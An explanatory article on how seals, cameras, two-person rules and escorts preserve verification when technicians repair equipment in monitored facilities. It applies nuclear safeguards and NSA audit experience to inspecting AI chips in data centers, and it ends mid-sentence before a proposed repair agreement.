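# Escorted maintenance, two-person rules and re-verification after part swaps in monitored facilities

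## What a repair inside a sealed facility puts in doubt

A monitored facility is a site whose owner has agreed to let an outside party confirm that the equipment or material inside matches what the owner declared, and continues to match. Nuclear plants and fuel stores are the established case. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and return to check whether anything has moved. When a machine breaks, somebody has to open the enclosure to repair it, and the outside party must then work out which of its earlier findings still hold. Escorted maintenance, two-person rules and re-verification address this problem.

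The operator owns or runs the facility and employs its technicians. The verifier is the outside party that needs convincing, such as an inspectorate or a treaty partner.

AI governance researchers want to treat data centers in a similar way. AI systems run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do the main computation in AI training and use, and inspectors can count these chips, unlike software. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech version that governments could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors and five included tamper-proof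 cameras. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites as precedent the IAEA, which has more than 23,000 seals installed at nuclear facilities.

There is precedent for using seals in monitoring, but much of it comes from enclosures that stay shut. In *Small device, big effect*, Wagman describes an inspector who seals a container or a hatch and returns years later to check it. Technicians must service the servers in a working data hall more often than that.

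### What a seal shows, and what a camera shows

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a seal as a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of an enclosure so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the enclosure. The inspector has to examine all three components of the sealing system (the enclosure, the seal, and the wire or cable that attaches the seal), because an intact seal proves very little if the cabinet has a hole in its back panel.

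A seal gives evidence of manipulation but no physical protection, as Finch, Chernikova and colleagues note in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, a paper on burying spent nuclear fuel. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a copper and brass cap no larger than a coin, with a wire threaded through it and unique markings on the inside. Wagman explains that an inspector checks it by cutting the wire and taking the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. The agency verified over 17,000 such passive seals in 2021. An active seal contains a battery and a circuit, and logs each opening and closing of its loop. A passive seal can therefore show whether someone has opened the closure, and an active seal can also show when and for how long, but neither records what anyone did while it was open.

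Cameras fill part of that gap. The agency uses them for long operations that would otherwise tie up an inspector. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) gives the example of refuelling a light water reactor, which can take weeks. A camera in a data hall would show who entered, which rack they opened and what they carried, as long as it all happened in view, but not which chip sits under a heat sink or what passed down a cable.

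The camera is also hard to trust because it hangs on a wall that the operator owns. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, called protecting cameras in that position a largely unsolved problem. The IAEA has since introduced a camera system with stronger security features, and it puts seals on its own monitoring equipment. A data center could not simply buy the same system, though. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that IAEA-grade cameras are not commercially available and falls back on an off-the-shelf model.

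Verifiers use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that an item checked once has not changed since, so that nobody needs to check it again. The IAEA glossary uses the phrase in several definitions but has no entry for it. According to the glossary, seals and cameras can confirm that a verified inventory is unchanged and so reduce the need to measure it again. Finch and colleagues cite a fuller definition, in which the information must be uninterrupted, authentic and good enough to support a definite conclusion that nobody is diverting material. They add that continuity is an outcome that the verifier must first attain and then maintain. Sealing a rack that nobody has inspected therefore does not establish what is in it.

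A spent fuel repository is the extreme case. Once it is closed, nobody can measure the fuel again, so verification depends entirely on the record. In a data hall, a verifier that has lost continuity of knowledge can in principle pull the equipment and check it again, though this takes time and disrupts operations. The nuclear rules treat a break in continuity similarly. According to the IAEA glossary, an anomaly in the seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and inspectors resolve it by verifying the material itself. If someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, the agency must normally be told by the fastest means available.

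### One failed accelerator, step by step

An accelerator might fail in a sealed data hall with racks of AI servers. Each rack holds compute trays, which are removable server units with several accelerators each. The verifier has already counted the trays, recorded their identities as a baseline for later comparison, sealed the racks and the doors, and put cameras in the aisles.

The repair requires an opening, meaning one authorized breach of a sealed space for maintenance, from removal of the seal to its replacement. The undeclared changes worth worrying about during an opening are taking equipment out, bringing equipment in, substituting one item for another, and copying information.

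A repair starts with a fault report, which will usually come from the operator's own monitoring software. Doubt can arise before anyone touches the hardware, because the verifier may have no independent way to check the fault. With a false report, the operator can get the facility opened when it had no other way to do so. The report also makes it easier to remove a working accelerator, which is now recorded as dead. The IAEA glossary lists both falsified records and false operating data as concealment methods.

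The entry permit then specifies who goes in, to which rack, with which tools and for how long. The main risk at this point is that technicians will add something to the facility. They carry laptops, test equipment, storage media and parts, and a loosely worded permit lets them bring in items that nobody will count on the way out.

Next someone removes the seal, but an inspector has to examine it first, because the authorized opening would otherwise hide any earlier unauthorized one. Once the seal is off, the only record is what people and cameras observe. The opening may also expose much more than the faulty part. If one seal closes a whole rack, every tray in it is now within reach, and all four kinds of change are possible.

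When the technician slides out a tray with a failed accelerator, several healthy ones come out with it, and someone could remove them from the facility. The tray may also contain drives that hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Someone could copy these weights, which can be worth far more to a thief than the chips.

A replacement comes from the spares store. Substitution is hard to spot during a repair because the repair itself replaces a part, so the verifier expects a new serial number in that slot. The verifier does not yet know whether the new part has the declared capabilities or whether anyone altered it in storage. If the store is outside the sealed space, the verifier has no continuity of knowledge for the spare.

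During the test that follows, the technician powers up the tray, runs diagnostics and perhaps loads firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. This work can let data out and bring in code that was never in the baseline. The aisle camera records the technician typing but doesn't show what is transferred.

After the repair, the rack gets a fresh seal, which preserves whatever is inside at that moment, including any undeclared change. From then on, every report of an intact seal will make it seem that all is well. The verifier therefore needs some check of the equipment between the test and the resealing.

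Finally, the failed part leaves the building to go back to the manufacturer or be destroyed. By then the seal is back in place, so a procedure that ends with resealing misses this step. The outgoing box could contain the failed accelerator, a working one, or extra parts from a neighboring tray, and a broken tray may still hold readable data. Nuclear inspectors know of a similar trick, in which someone replaces a real fuel assembly with a dummy.

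### Whom the second person answers to

The natural remedy is to send two people so that each can watch the other. Whether this helps depends on who is suspected, and the same procedure is used for two quite different suspicions.

In custody, an owner protects its property against a disloyal individual. Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017) applies the same principle to vaults, weapons and laboratories: no one person can reach the asset alone. In verification, an outsider checks an owner who may itself be cheating. Johnston and Maerli compared the two for nuclear material and found them close to opposite on most points. The custodian owns the building and has its staff on its side, whereas the inspector works in a building that belongs to the suspect, who is there all the time and often alone with the inspector's equipment. An employee who helps a state to cheat is typically being loyal,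 and can call on a national laboratory system, while a thief has only a few friends to help. Johnston and Maerli put the difference in people and money at a factor of a million to a billion.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one technician in a hundred would take a bribe and that the operator pairs technicians at random. Both members of a pair would then be corrupt about once in 10,000 pairs, which is why the two-person rule is attractive. But if the operator has decided to cheat, it chooses the pair and briefs both technicians. Their decisions are then no longer independent, and the chance that both go along is roughly the chance that the operator is cheating, which is what the verifier is trying to determine.

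Pedersen recounts two robberies, both failures of custody rather than maintenance, in which somebody gained control of both people entrusted with access to a vault. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An insider told the robbers which two, and the robbers threatened both until they gave in. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, a gang took hostages from the households of two officials who had keys to the vault, and the two men let the gang in after closing time. An operator already has a good deal of that control over the people on its payroll.

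Two employees still provide slightly more assurance than one, because employees sometimes refuse to help conceal a violation, or disclose it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblower programs among six possible layers of verification for AI, but rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A verifier could reasonably take some comfort from a second employee's signature on a repair log, but could not treat it as the word of an independent witness.

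For verification, the second person must answer to the verifier, or to a third party that both sides accept, and must know enough about the work to recognize a wrong act. The operator will often dislike this, because the racks hold its secrets and a foreign observer at an open tray is itself a custody problem. Johnston and Maerli note that espionage concerns may prevent inspectors from handling the host's containers at all, which leaves the host's staff to fit the seals while the inspectors watch. They also insist that custody and verification must operate in the same building without interfering with each other. In the data hall, that could mean having a technician, a colleague who guards the operator's secrets, and an observer for the verifier at the same tray.

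Frequent maintenance, however, is a reason to let operators handle seals themselves. Finch and colleagues expect that operators will almost certainly have to apply and remove the seals on spent-fuel transport casks, because the work may come up daily, although this was not the practice when they wrote. The IAEA glossary already mentions states that allow facility operators to attach the agency's electronic seals to items for shipment. It also provides for equipment that the agency and an operator use jointly, with extra measures to keep the agency's conclusions independent. Johnston and Maerli considered this kind of sharing dubious. The agency's practice suggests that it is tolerable when the device produces evidence that the operator cannot forge. That condition is hard to meet in a server repair, where people carry out the important steps by hand.

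### When the openings add up

A single repair puts one tray or rack in doubt. The larger worry is what nuclear inspectors call protracted diversion, the removal of material in small amounts that add up to a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. AI chips have no agreed equivalent, but Scher and Thiergart mention 5,000 chips as a small-to-medium cluster that could join others in a covert training run. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, and might miss smaller ones. Satellites might therefore miss a cluster of 5,000 stolen chips that could contribute to such a run.

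With four accelerators to a tray, an operator would need to falsify 1,250 tray removals to steal 5,000 accelerators. Suppose the verifier's checks catch only one false removal in a hundred. If each check is independent of the others, the operator's chance of getting through all 1,250 is 0.99^1,250, or about four in a million. Even weak checks can therefore be effective against slow theft. But they would catch only one in a hundred attempts at a change that needs to succeed only once, such as copying a set of model weights, and every further repair gives the operator another chance to try.

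That first result depends mostly on the independence assumption. A method that fools the check once will probably fool it again, in which case the 1,250 removals are closer to one chance of detection than to 1,250. Watching everything would be difficult too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A facility may begin with a perfect baseline and then be opened hundreds or thousands of times, each time with its own spare part and pair of witnesses. How much of the original assurance remains depends on what the procedures catch at each opening and how often the hardware breaks.

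## The two-person rule

Nuclear weapons need maintenance too, and anyone left alone with one could damage it or tamper with its controls. The American military's central protection against this is the two-person concept. The exact wording is in the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) and in the longer instruction that replaced it, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which the service amended in 2022. ("Surety" is the military's word for keeping a weapon safe, secure and under control.)

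Under both instructions a team consists of at least two people, and every member must:

- hold certification under the personnel reliability program, which screens people for nuclear duty and keeps monitoring them afterwards;
- know the surety requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly;
- have completed nuclear surety training;
- hold a designation to perform that task.

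The third condition is the most important part of the rule. Under it, two people who each hold every certificate the service issues still do not form a team for a job that only one of them understands. The newer instruction adds that a commander must authorize the members and a supervisor must verify that they qualify.

The Air Force now claims less for the two-person rule than it once did. In 2013 it said the rule ensured that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. Since 2020 the stated aim has been to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The later wording is more realistic, since a person standing next to a weapon can often act faster than a partner can intervene.

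A no-lone zone is an area where the two-person rule always applies, so at least two authorized people must be present during any task. The Air Force marks these zones at their internal entry points and forbids signs on the outside, presumably because a sign would show an intruder where to go. Once work begins, team members must keep the rule in force until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. They must immediately stop any incorrect procedure and report it.

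A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon or one of its critical components, the certified parts that the service protects against tampering, even if there is no evidence that the person did anything. Competent tampering leaves no obvious trace, so a rule that required signs of damage would miss the worst cases. Under a supplement for US forces in Europe, a two-person team responds by determining whether anyone did something unauthorized, inspecting the components involved and carrying out any available functional checks. If someone has stored a critical component improperly and the investigation cannot positively rule out tampering, the component loses its certification. A verifier who loses continuity of knowledge over a server rack may similarly be unable to rule out tampering.

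Air Force guards who control entry to a no-lone zone are themselves subject to the two-person rule, but they cannot form a team with anyone inside. A guard at the door cannot see the work and has another job to do. If the guard counted, a technician could be alone with the weapon while the records listed two people. Two people with only interim certification also cannot form a team, because the Air Force has not finished vetting either of them. Someone with interim certification may work with a fully certified partner.

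The interim rule also reveals a standing exception to the two-person rule. Someone with interim certification may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may. That pilot has no partner on board, so the Air Force relies only on vetting.

The US Energy Department, whose Pantex plant in Texas assembles and dismantles the warheads, has its own two-person rule for nuclear explosives and certifies workers through a separate Human Reliability Program. The principle is the same as in the Air Force, but Pantex technicians take weapons apart, while Air Force crews mostly handle them as closed units. A partner at Pantex therefore has to judge work on exposed internal parts, which is closer to what an observer at an open compute tray does.

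A team member can also know too much. The Air Force bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from its teams. Sigma 14 is an Energy Department category for information about how someone might bypass a weapon's controls. The ideal partner knows enough to recognize a wrong act, but not enough to carry out the most dangerous ones. Such a person may be hard to find for server repair, because spotting malicious firmware takes largely the same skills as writing it.

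### Dual authorization, separation of duties and joint custody

Dual authorization requires two people to approve an action before it can happen, for example by turning two keys or entering two passwords. They need not watch each other or understand the work that follows. The Air Force uses dual authorization for storage, where a vault holding critical components can have two padlocks so that no one can open it alone. But the locks control only entry. If one of the people who opened the vault leaves, the other is alone inside, which the two-person rule forbids but dual authorization does not.

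The U.S. Air Force sometimes uses split knowledge in place of a second observer. At a missile launch control center from which crews have removed all critical components, one qualified person may watch a particular door while a maintenance team works, provided that two combination locks secure the entrance. In one version, the watcher knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The original 2020 instruction said the watcher had "at least one" combination, which allowed for knowing both. The 2022 amendment changed this to one and added that no individual team member may ever know both.

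Separation of duties divides a process among people who may never meet. The clerk who orders a spare accelerator does not receive it, and the person who receives it does not install it. This makes a false record harder to create, because several people would have to falsify their parts of it, but it does little to prevent tampering by a technician who works alone at the rack for ten minutes.

In joint custody, two parties with different interests each keep a representative beside the asset. The closest case in the Air Force instruction is at allied bases where American units guard nuclear weapons. Foreign nationals may join a two-person team there if their own country runs an equivalent reliability program. In some situations, an American custodian must still be present until the weapon's authorized release so that American custody never lapses.

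Rivals could not simply copy the certification requirement, because neither would accept the other's vetting as evidence of good faith. The requirement therefore adds very little for a verifier watching an operator's technician.

### Hard cases

A team member can sometimes go out of sight briefly without breaking the rule. If a team has more than two members, one may go out of sight, for example into a lavatory, as long as nothing there gives access to the weapon and the others know where the person is and why. A momentary breach is not a violation if nobody had the opportunity to do anything wrong. The Air Force also allows one member to be briefly out of sight to perform a specific task when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

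This last allowance seems to conflict with the rest, since working unobserved gives a person an opportunity to do something unauthorized. It makes sense only if the task gives no access to anything sensitive, which would often not be the case in a data hall. A technician behind a server rack can be hidden from someone in front of it, and can plug in a small storage device in a second or two. What the person could reach would therefore be a better test there than how long they were out of sight.

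An emergency suspends the rule only if it immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security. Exercises do not count, and someone must report the event. The European supplement requires commanders to investigate emergency responses. The emergency therefore excuses the person who acted alone, but the equipment still needs inspection. This is right because an insider could pull a fire alarm to be alone with the equipment. For AI servers, the same definition would cover smoke or a coolant leak near live equipment, but not a stalled training run, however expensive the delay.

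Two people do not count as a two-person team if one of them cannot follow the work. A security guard watching a firmware engineer would therefore not satisfy the rule, however attentive the guard was. An unqualified person may enter a no-lone zone only when escorted by a full two-person team, so an expert accompanied by a layman needs at least one more expert.

Even a second expert may have trouble spotting an unauthorized step, depending on how the work is organized. The Air Force makes deviations easier to notice by requiring maintainers to perform nuclear surety procedures exactly as written. When they troubleshoot certain faults on a loaded aircraft, they must rely on the built-in test system and not on their own judgment. If the approved procedures do not cover the fault, their command must consult the engineers responsible for the system. An observer with the same checklist can see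 when someone departs from it. Server technicians often improvise, for instance by swapping a suspect part with a healthy one to see whether the fault moves, so an observer would have trouble telling an unauthorized step from a reasonable guess. Strict scripts would help, but they would slow repairs somewhat.

Two colleagues who have agreed to cheat defeat the rule entirely, and their two signatures make a false record more credible. Random pairing offers only limited protection. Suppose a site has 20 technicians, two of whom are conspiring, and draws a random pair for each repair. There are 190 possible pairs, so the conspirators work together on one repair in 190 on average. Over 200 repairs, they have about a 65% chance of being paired at least once, and they can follow the rules until then. An outside observer at every repair would remove that opportunity.

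### What a second checker adds

Even two honest people may both miss a mistake. If each misses an error with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so a second checker would reduce undetected errors tenfold.

Independence is a generous assumption. Partners have usually had the same training, read the same work order and looked at the same misprinted label, and one may defer to the other. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, proposed a way to allow for this. The method is known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, and its authors wrote it for estimating how human error affects safety equipment in nuclear plants. It has five levels of dependence between one task and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations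 Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate the formulas from the final 1983 edition and show that all five are cases of one equation:

probability of a second miss, given a first = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *k* is the probability that the second person would miss the error when working independently, and *a* is the degree of dependence. One way to read the equation is that in a fraction *a* of cases the second person simply repeats the first one's failure, and otherwise checks as if alone. The value of *a* is 0 for no dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. With *k* = 0.1, the results are:

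| Dependence | Second person misses what the first missed | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Under high dependence, the second checker catches a little under half of the errors the first misses, instead of the nine tenths an independent checker would catch. The second checker catches none of them if dependence is complete.

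Dependence raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If each misses one error in a hundred, the joint failure rate is 0.0001 under independence, about 0.0006 under low dependence and about 0.005 under high dependence, fifty times the independent figure. The equation also implies that, however careful the two people are, the second cannot reduce undetected errors by more than a factor of 20 under low dependence, 7 under moderate and 2 under high. Past a certain point, a verifier gains more from making the second check different from the first than from making either person more diligent. For example, the observer might read a part's identity electronically while the technician reads the label.

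Swain and Guttmann illustrate the problem with a technician who calibrates three instruments in turn. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a wrong setting, and the mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong once in a million times. But the technician uses the same test equipment for all three. Suppose the technician sets up that equipment incorrectly one time in a hundred. All three instruments will then seem to need adjusting, and the technician will set them all wrong unless this raises suspicion. With the handbook's estimates of how likely that is, all three end up wrong about five times in ten thousand, or 500 times as often as if the mistakes were independent. In a data hall, a wrong entry in a shared inventory database could mislead the technician and the observer in the same way.

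The numbers have weak support. Swain and Guttmann chose the weights because they led to believable answers, and discarded an earlier scale because its lowest step was too large a jump. Yang and Park note that the values never had a documented technical basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their own estimates come from student operators running a simulated reactor startup. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, well above the 5% that THERP assigns to low dependence. However, each estimate is based on 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two double failures. Because every pair had at least one double failure, the estimates may be too high. The students were also performing successive actions, not checking a colleague's work. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that dependence is often substantial, but it can't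 be used to estimate dependence between two people at a server rack.

More importantly, the formulas describe error, not malice. A saboteur can wait until a partner looks away, so an honest partner who is attentive 90% of the time does not have a 90% chance of catching a patient insider. It would be a mistake to use 0.01 in an assurance calculation as the chance that a cheating operator goes undetected.

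### Whether a second person can make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding guards to a nuclear site can reduce its security. People tend to slacken when they believe somebody else is also watching. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Each additional guard might also be an insider threat.

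The first objection can be quantified. Suppose that a technician working alone misses 5% of errors, and that each member of a pair relaxes because the other is there. If their failures are independent, the pair does worse than the lone technician only if each member's miss rate rises above about 22%, more than four times the original. Under THERP's high dependence, a rise to just over 9% is enough. Sagan's worry is therefore most serious for partners who think alike and rely on each other, as many experienced maintenance crews do.

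A similar analysis applies to his point about insiders. Let *p* be the small chance that any given employee is corrupt, independently of the others. With one person on the job, the chance of a corrupt act is *p*. With two, it is more likely that at least one is corrupt, but a lone culprit has to get past an honest partner. If the culprit succeeds with probability *q*, the total risk is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*², where the last term covers two corrupt partners. This is lower than *p* exactly when *q* is below one half, whatever the value of *p*, so a second person reduces the risk only if an honest partner stops or deters more than half of attempts. A trained colleague watching a physical task could probably do that, but a bored one who cannot interpret what is on the screen might not, and the owner would then have added a potential thief to the room for no benefit.

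Other researchers have been more favorable to redundancy. In a 1991 study of organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described overlapping checks among staff as one reason dangerous operations there so rarely go wrong. The two-person concept also makes watching the partner an explicit duty, which ordinary redundancy does not. The Air Force's 2013 instruction, and the 2020 one as first issued, made a service member's failure to observe the central provisions an offense under military law. Personal liability should counter some of the slackening Sagan describes, although it also gives people a reason to keep quiet about a lapse. On balance, his argument seems to be a good reason to choose and test the second person carefully, but a weak reason to send technicians in alone.

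### The NSA's server rooms

Some direct evidence comes from data centers. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. His disclosures began in June 2013, and the NSA responded with 40 security measures called Secure the Net. One of them was two-person access control for data centers and machine rooms.

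Congress later asked whether the measures had worked. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the 40 measures between January and July 2016, visited four sites and published the results that August. The agency had only partly implemented two-person access. Staff followed consistent processes to authorize entry to the rooms, but the agency had no guidance on managing keys. At three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment. They also found too little oversight of the people and equipment inside the rooms.

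The control was therefore stronger at the door than at the machines. Two people can follow the rule by entering a room together and then work in different aisles. If the racks are unlocked, each of them can reach equipment unrelated to the job. The auditors tested this by trying to get into the racks, and anyone assessing a monitored data center should do the same, because an entry log with two names on every line would not reveal the problem.

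The agency's tracking of its own progress was unreliable. Its director had wanted all 40 measures finished by June 2015, and in that month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. According to the inspector general, it had no detailed plan for measuring completion and counted some measures as finished when they were only partly in place. NSA officials replied that they had acted quickly because the leak made the work urgent, called their progress a good news story and agreed with all the recommendations. Pressure to show results is enough to explain the agency's conduct without suspecting bad faith. It recorded that it had acted and paid less attention to whether the measures worked.

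In a 2018 report, the NSA's inspector general criticized unscanned flash drives and inaccurate or incomplete security plans, according to The Hill's *NSA watchdog finds ‘many issues of non-compliance’ in agency’s data handling*. In July 2019, Defense One (2019) reported the same two complaints and a third, that the agency was not properly protecting data centers and equipment rooms with two-person access controls. Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, reports that all three were still on the inspector general's list in February 2022, more than eight years after the leak. It is unclear whether the agency has since closed the two-person finding.

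The wording hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, so the later entry may repeat an old recommendation rather than reflect a new inspection. The four sites in the 2016 audit were not a statistical sample, and the report is so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot tell how often anyone was alone with the servers. Even perfect two-person access would not have solved the whole problem that Snowden exposed, since an administrator can copy files from a terminal without going near a rack.

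Still, the NSA was well placed to make the rule work. It controlled its own buildings, employed people with security clearances and had just suffered one of the largest leaks in its history. A commercial operator would have less reason to follow the rule, particularly if it slowed every repair and existed mainly to reassure an outside party.

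## Escorts for technicians who may not work alone

The two-person rule works only if a site has enough qualified people to form a team, and for some repairs it has none. The only engineer who understands a failed network switch may work for the manufacturer, visit twice a year and hold none of the site's approvals. Sites usually let such a person in with an escort.

An escort watches the visitor continuously, has the authority to stop the work and is accountable for the result. Guards, by contrast, control doors and respond to attacks, and most could not tell whether a technician is holding the right part. A guide takes visitors where they need to go and keeps them away from hazards, but has no duty to judge what they do there.

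The second member of a two-person team has a role similar to an escort's, except that team members watch each other and both know enough to catch a wrong act. An escorted visitor may not know the site's rules and has no duty to watch the escort. When one escort accompanies one visitor, nobody supervises the escort, who could tamper with the equipment or ask the visitor to do it, passing it off as normal procedure.

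### What the nuclear rules require

The U.S. Air Force avoids that problem by requiring a full two-person team as escort. Its 2013 instruction also limits the visitor to a specific task and calls for escorts who can detect incorrect acts. That last condition can be hard to meet, because sites often bring in specialists for work that nobody there knows how to do. Even escorts who are expert in handling the weapon may be unable to follow the specialist's work.

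Civilian nuclear plants in the United States use lighter supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, sets the rules in section 73.55 of its regulations, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*. The version described here was in force in July 2026 and appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Visitors must show government-issued identification, sign a register that records their employer, citizenship and reason for visiting, and wear a badge showing that they need an escort. The plant must turn away anyone currently listed as barred in the industry's shared databases. Escorts need training, permission to enter unescorted every area where they accompany visitors, and a way to call security promptly.

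When a visitor is there to work, the escort must also be "generally knowledgeable" about the activity. This is a modest standard. An escort who knows pumps in general would probably notice a technician dismantling the wrong one, but might miss a bearing deliberately fitted badly.

The regulation contains no fixed ratio of visitors to escorts. Each plant sets its own ratios in its security plan, one for the protected area inside the fence and one for the vital areas that hold the most important equipment. The plant must protect the plan from unauthorized disclosure, so outsiders generally cannot look up the ratios. A ratio means little without the layout. One escort can watch five people around a single pump, but if they are working behind five different server racks, the escort can watch each of them for at most a fifth of the time, which is not continuous observation.

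Plants vet regular workers instead of escorting them. Contractors who need frequent or extended unescorted access must pass background and fitness-for-duty checks, and then receive a badge showing that they need no escort. They can usually work alone, because a plant must impose a two-person rule in vital areas only in response to a credible threat. The same reasoning would favor vetting the technicians who come to a data center every day, but a verifier could not rely on the operator's vetting.

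Plant searches also serve a narrower purpose than data center searches would need to. Guards search people, vehicles and materials on the way in for weapons, explosives and other means of sabotage. A verifier of AI chips would worry at least as much about what leaves the site.

These rules may soon loosen. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed moving the detailed access requirements in section 73.55 into voluntary guidance. Plants would still have to restrict unauthorized access, but would have more freedom to decide how. Under another part of the proposal, companies building reactors could escort some construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug and alcohol testing program. This flexibility may suit a regulator that can inspect a plant and penalize its owner, but a foreign verifier with less power would probably want a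 fixed rule, because a breach of one is easier to prove.

### Rules for computer maintenance

Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of security controls for computer systems that federal agencies and many companies use. Under MA-5, the control on maintenance personnel, an organization keeps a list of authorized maintainers and checks that anyone working unescorted has the required access. For everyone else, it appoints supervisors who have the required access and the technical competence to oversee the work.

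A stricter version of MA-5 covers maintainers who lack clearance or are not US citizens. Their escorts must be fully cleared and technically qualified. Before work starts, the organization must also wipe the machine's volatile memory, which holds data only while the power is on, and remove or disconnect its permanent storage and lock it away. If it cannot do this, it needs some other safeguard. These steps are sensible and make the escort's job easier, since nobody can copy model weights from a drive that is locked away. In the compute-tray repair, an operator could pull the drives before the vendor's engineer starts work.

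The control on maintenance tools, MA-3, requires the organization to approve and monitor the tools that technicians use. Additional provisions require it to inspect the tools for improper modifications and scan diagnostic media for malicious code before use. Equipment that holds the organization's information must stay on site unless staff confirm that the information is gone, wipe or destroy the equipment, or obtain an explicit exemption. For a busy data hall, keeping the equipment on site is probably simplest. The hall could have its own laptops and test equipment for visitors to use and leave behind. The operator and the verifier could inspect this equipment together once and lock it up between jobs, instead of examining a different laptop at every visit.

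The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed SP 800-53 and other common standards and found that none was designed with AI training in mind. It recommends starting from NIST's control set for high-impact systems and adding rules specific to AI. That set already includes the stricter escort provision, so an AI company that followed this advice would have a reasonable written escort rule.

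### Draft standards for AI data centers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It describes protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers and spies. The draft assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

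Draft version 0.1 requires any system that can reach protected information over a network to be inside a hardened area called a Red Zone. Two authorized people must be present there at all times. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including vendors and staff with the second-highest clearance, must be continuously escorted by someone with the highest, and the site must log everything they do.

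A vendor's repair would therefore put the vendor's engineer and at least two cleared members of staff in the zone, but only one of the staff has to stay with the engineer. The other could be several aisles away, and as the NSA audits showed, controlling who enters a room does not guarantee control over what happens at the racks. The escort provision also requires the escort to be cleared, but not to understand the repair.

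The draft by Thiergart and colleagues does not yet have a maintenance section. It is a partial set of additions to NIST SP 800-53 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues expect sites to need most of the controls in existing high-security standards as well, so NIST's maintenance controls could fill the gap.

In this design, hardware limits how fast data can leave the innermost network, so copying out a large model's weights would take impractically long. Escorts matter partly because a technician could bypass this limit by walking out with a drive. But every escort works for the AI company, and the company's own security chief or site security manager accredits the facility, so a verifier would have no independent witness.

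NIST's newest work on the subject, a July draft titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), adds no escort rules. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, its staff and the supply chain to a separate project. Guo and Tomlinson do note that hardware in these data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and they include contractors among the insiders who might steal or sabotage models. If failures are that common, an escort rule designed for occasional visitors will have to work for routine maintenance.

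### Who escorts the inspector

The IAEA's standard nuclear safeguards agreement also allows a state to send representatives to escort inspectors, provided that the representatives do not delay or impede the inspection. The state may want to protect reactor designs, trade secrets or military information that has nothing to do with the inspection.

The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, lets a state ask for managed access. The two sides then arrange the visit to protect sensitive information or meet safety and security requirements. The arrangements must still let the agency do what it needs to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules for challenge inspections, which one member state can request of another at short notice. The host may cover equipment,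 put away papers and log off computers, but must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

In a data hall, the operator's escort would be watching the inspector while the inspector watched the operator's technician. Each side needs to know in advance what the other may see. For the repair of a compute tray, a workable agreement might look like this:

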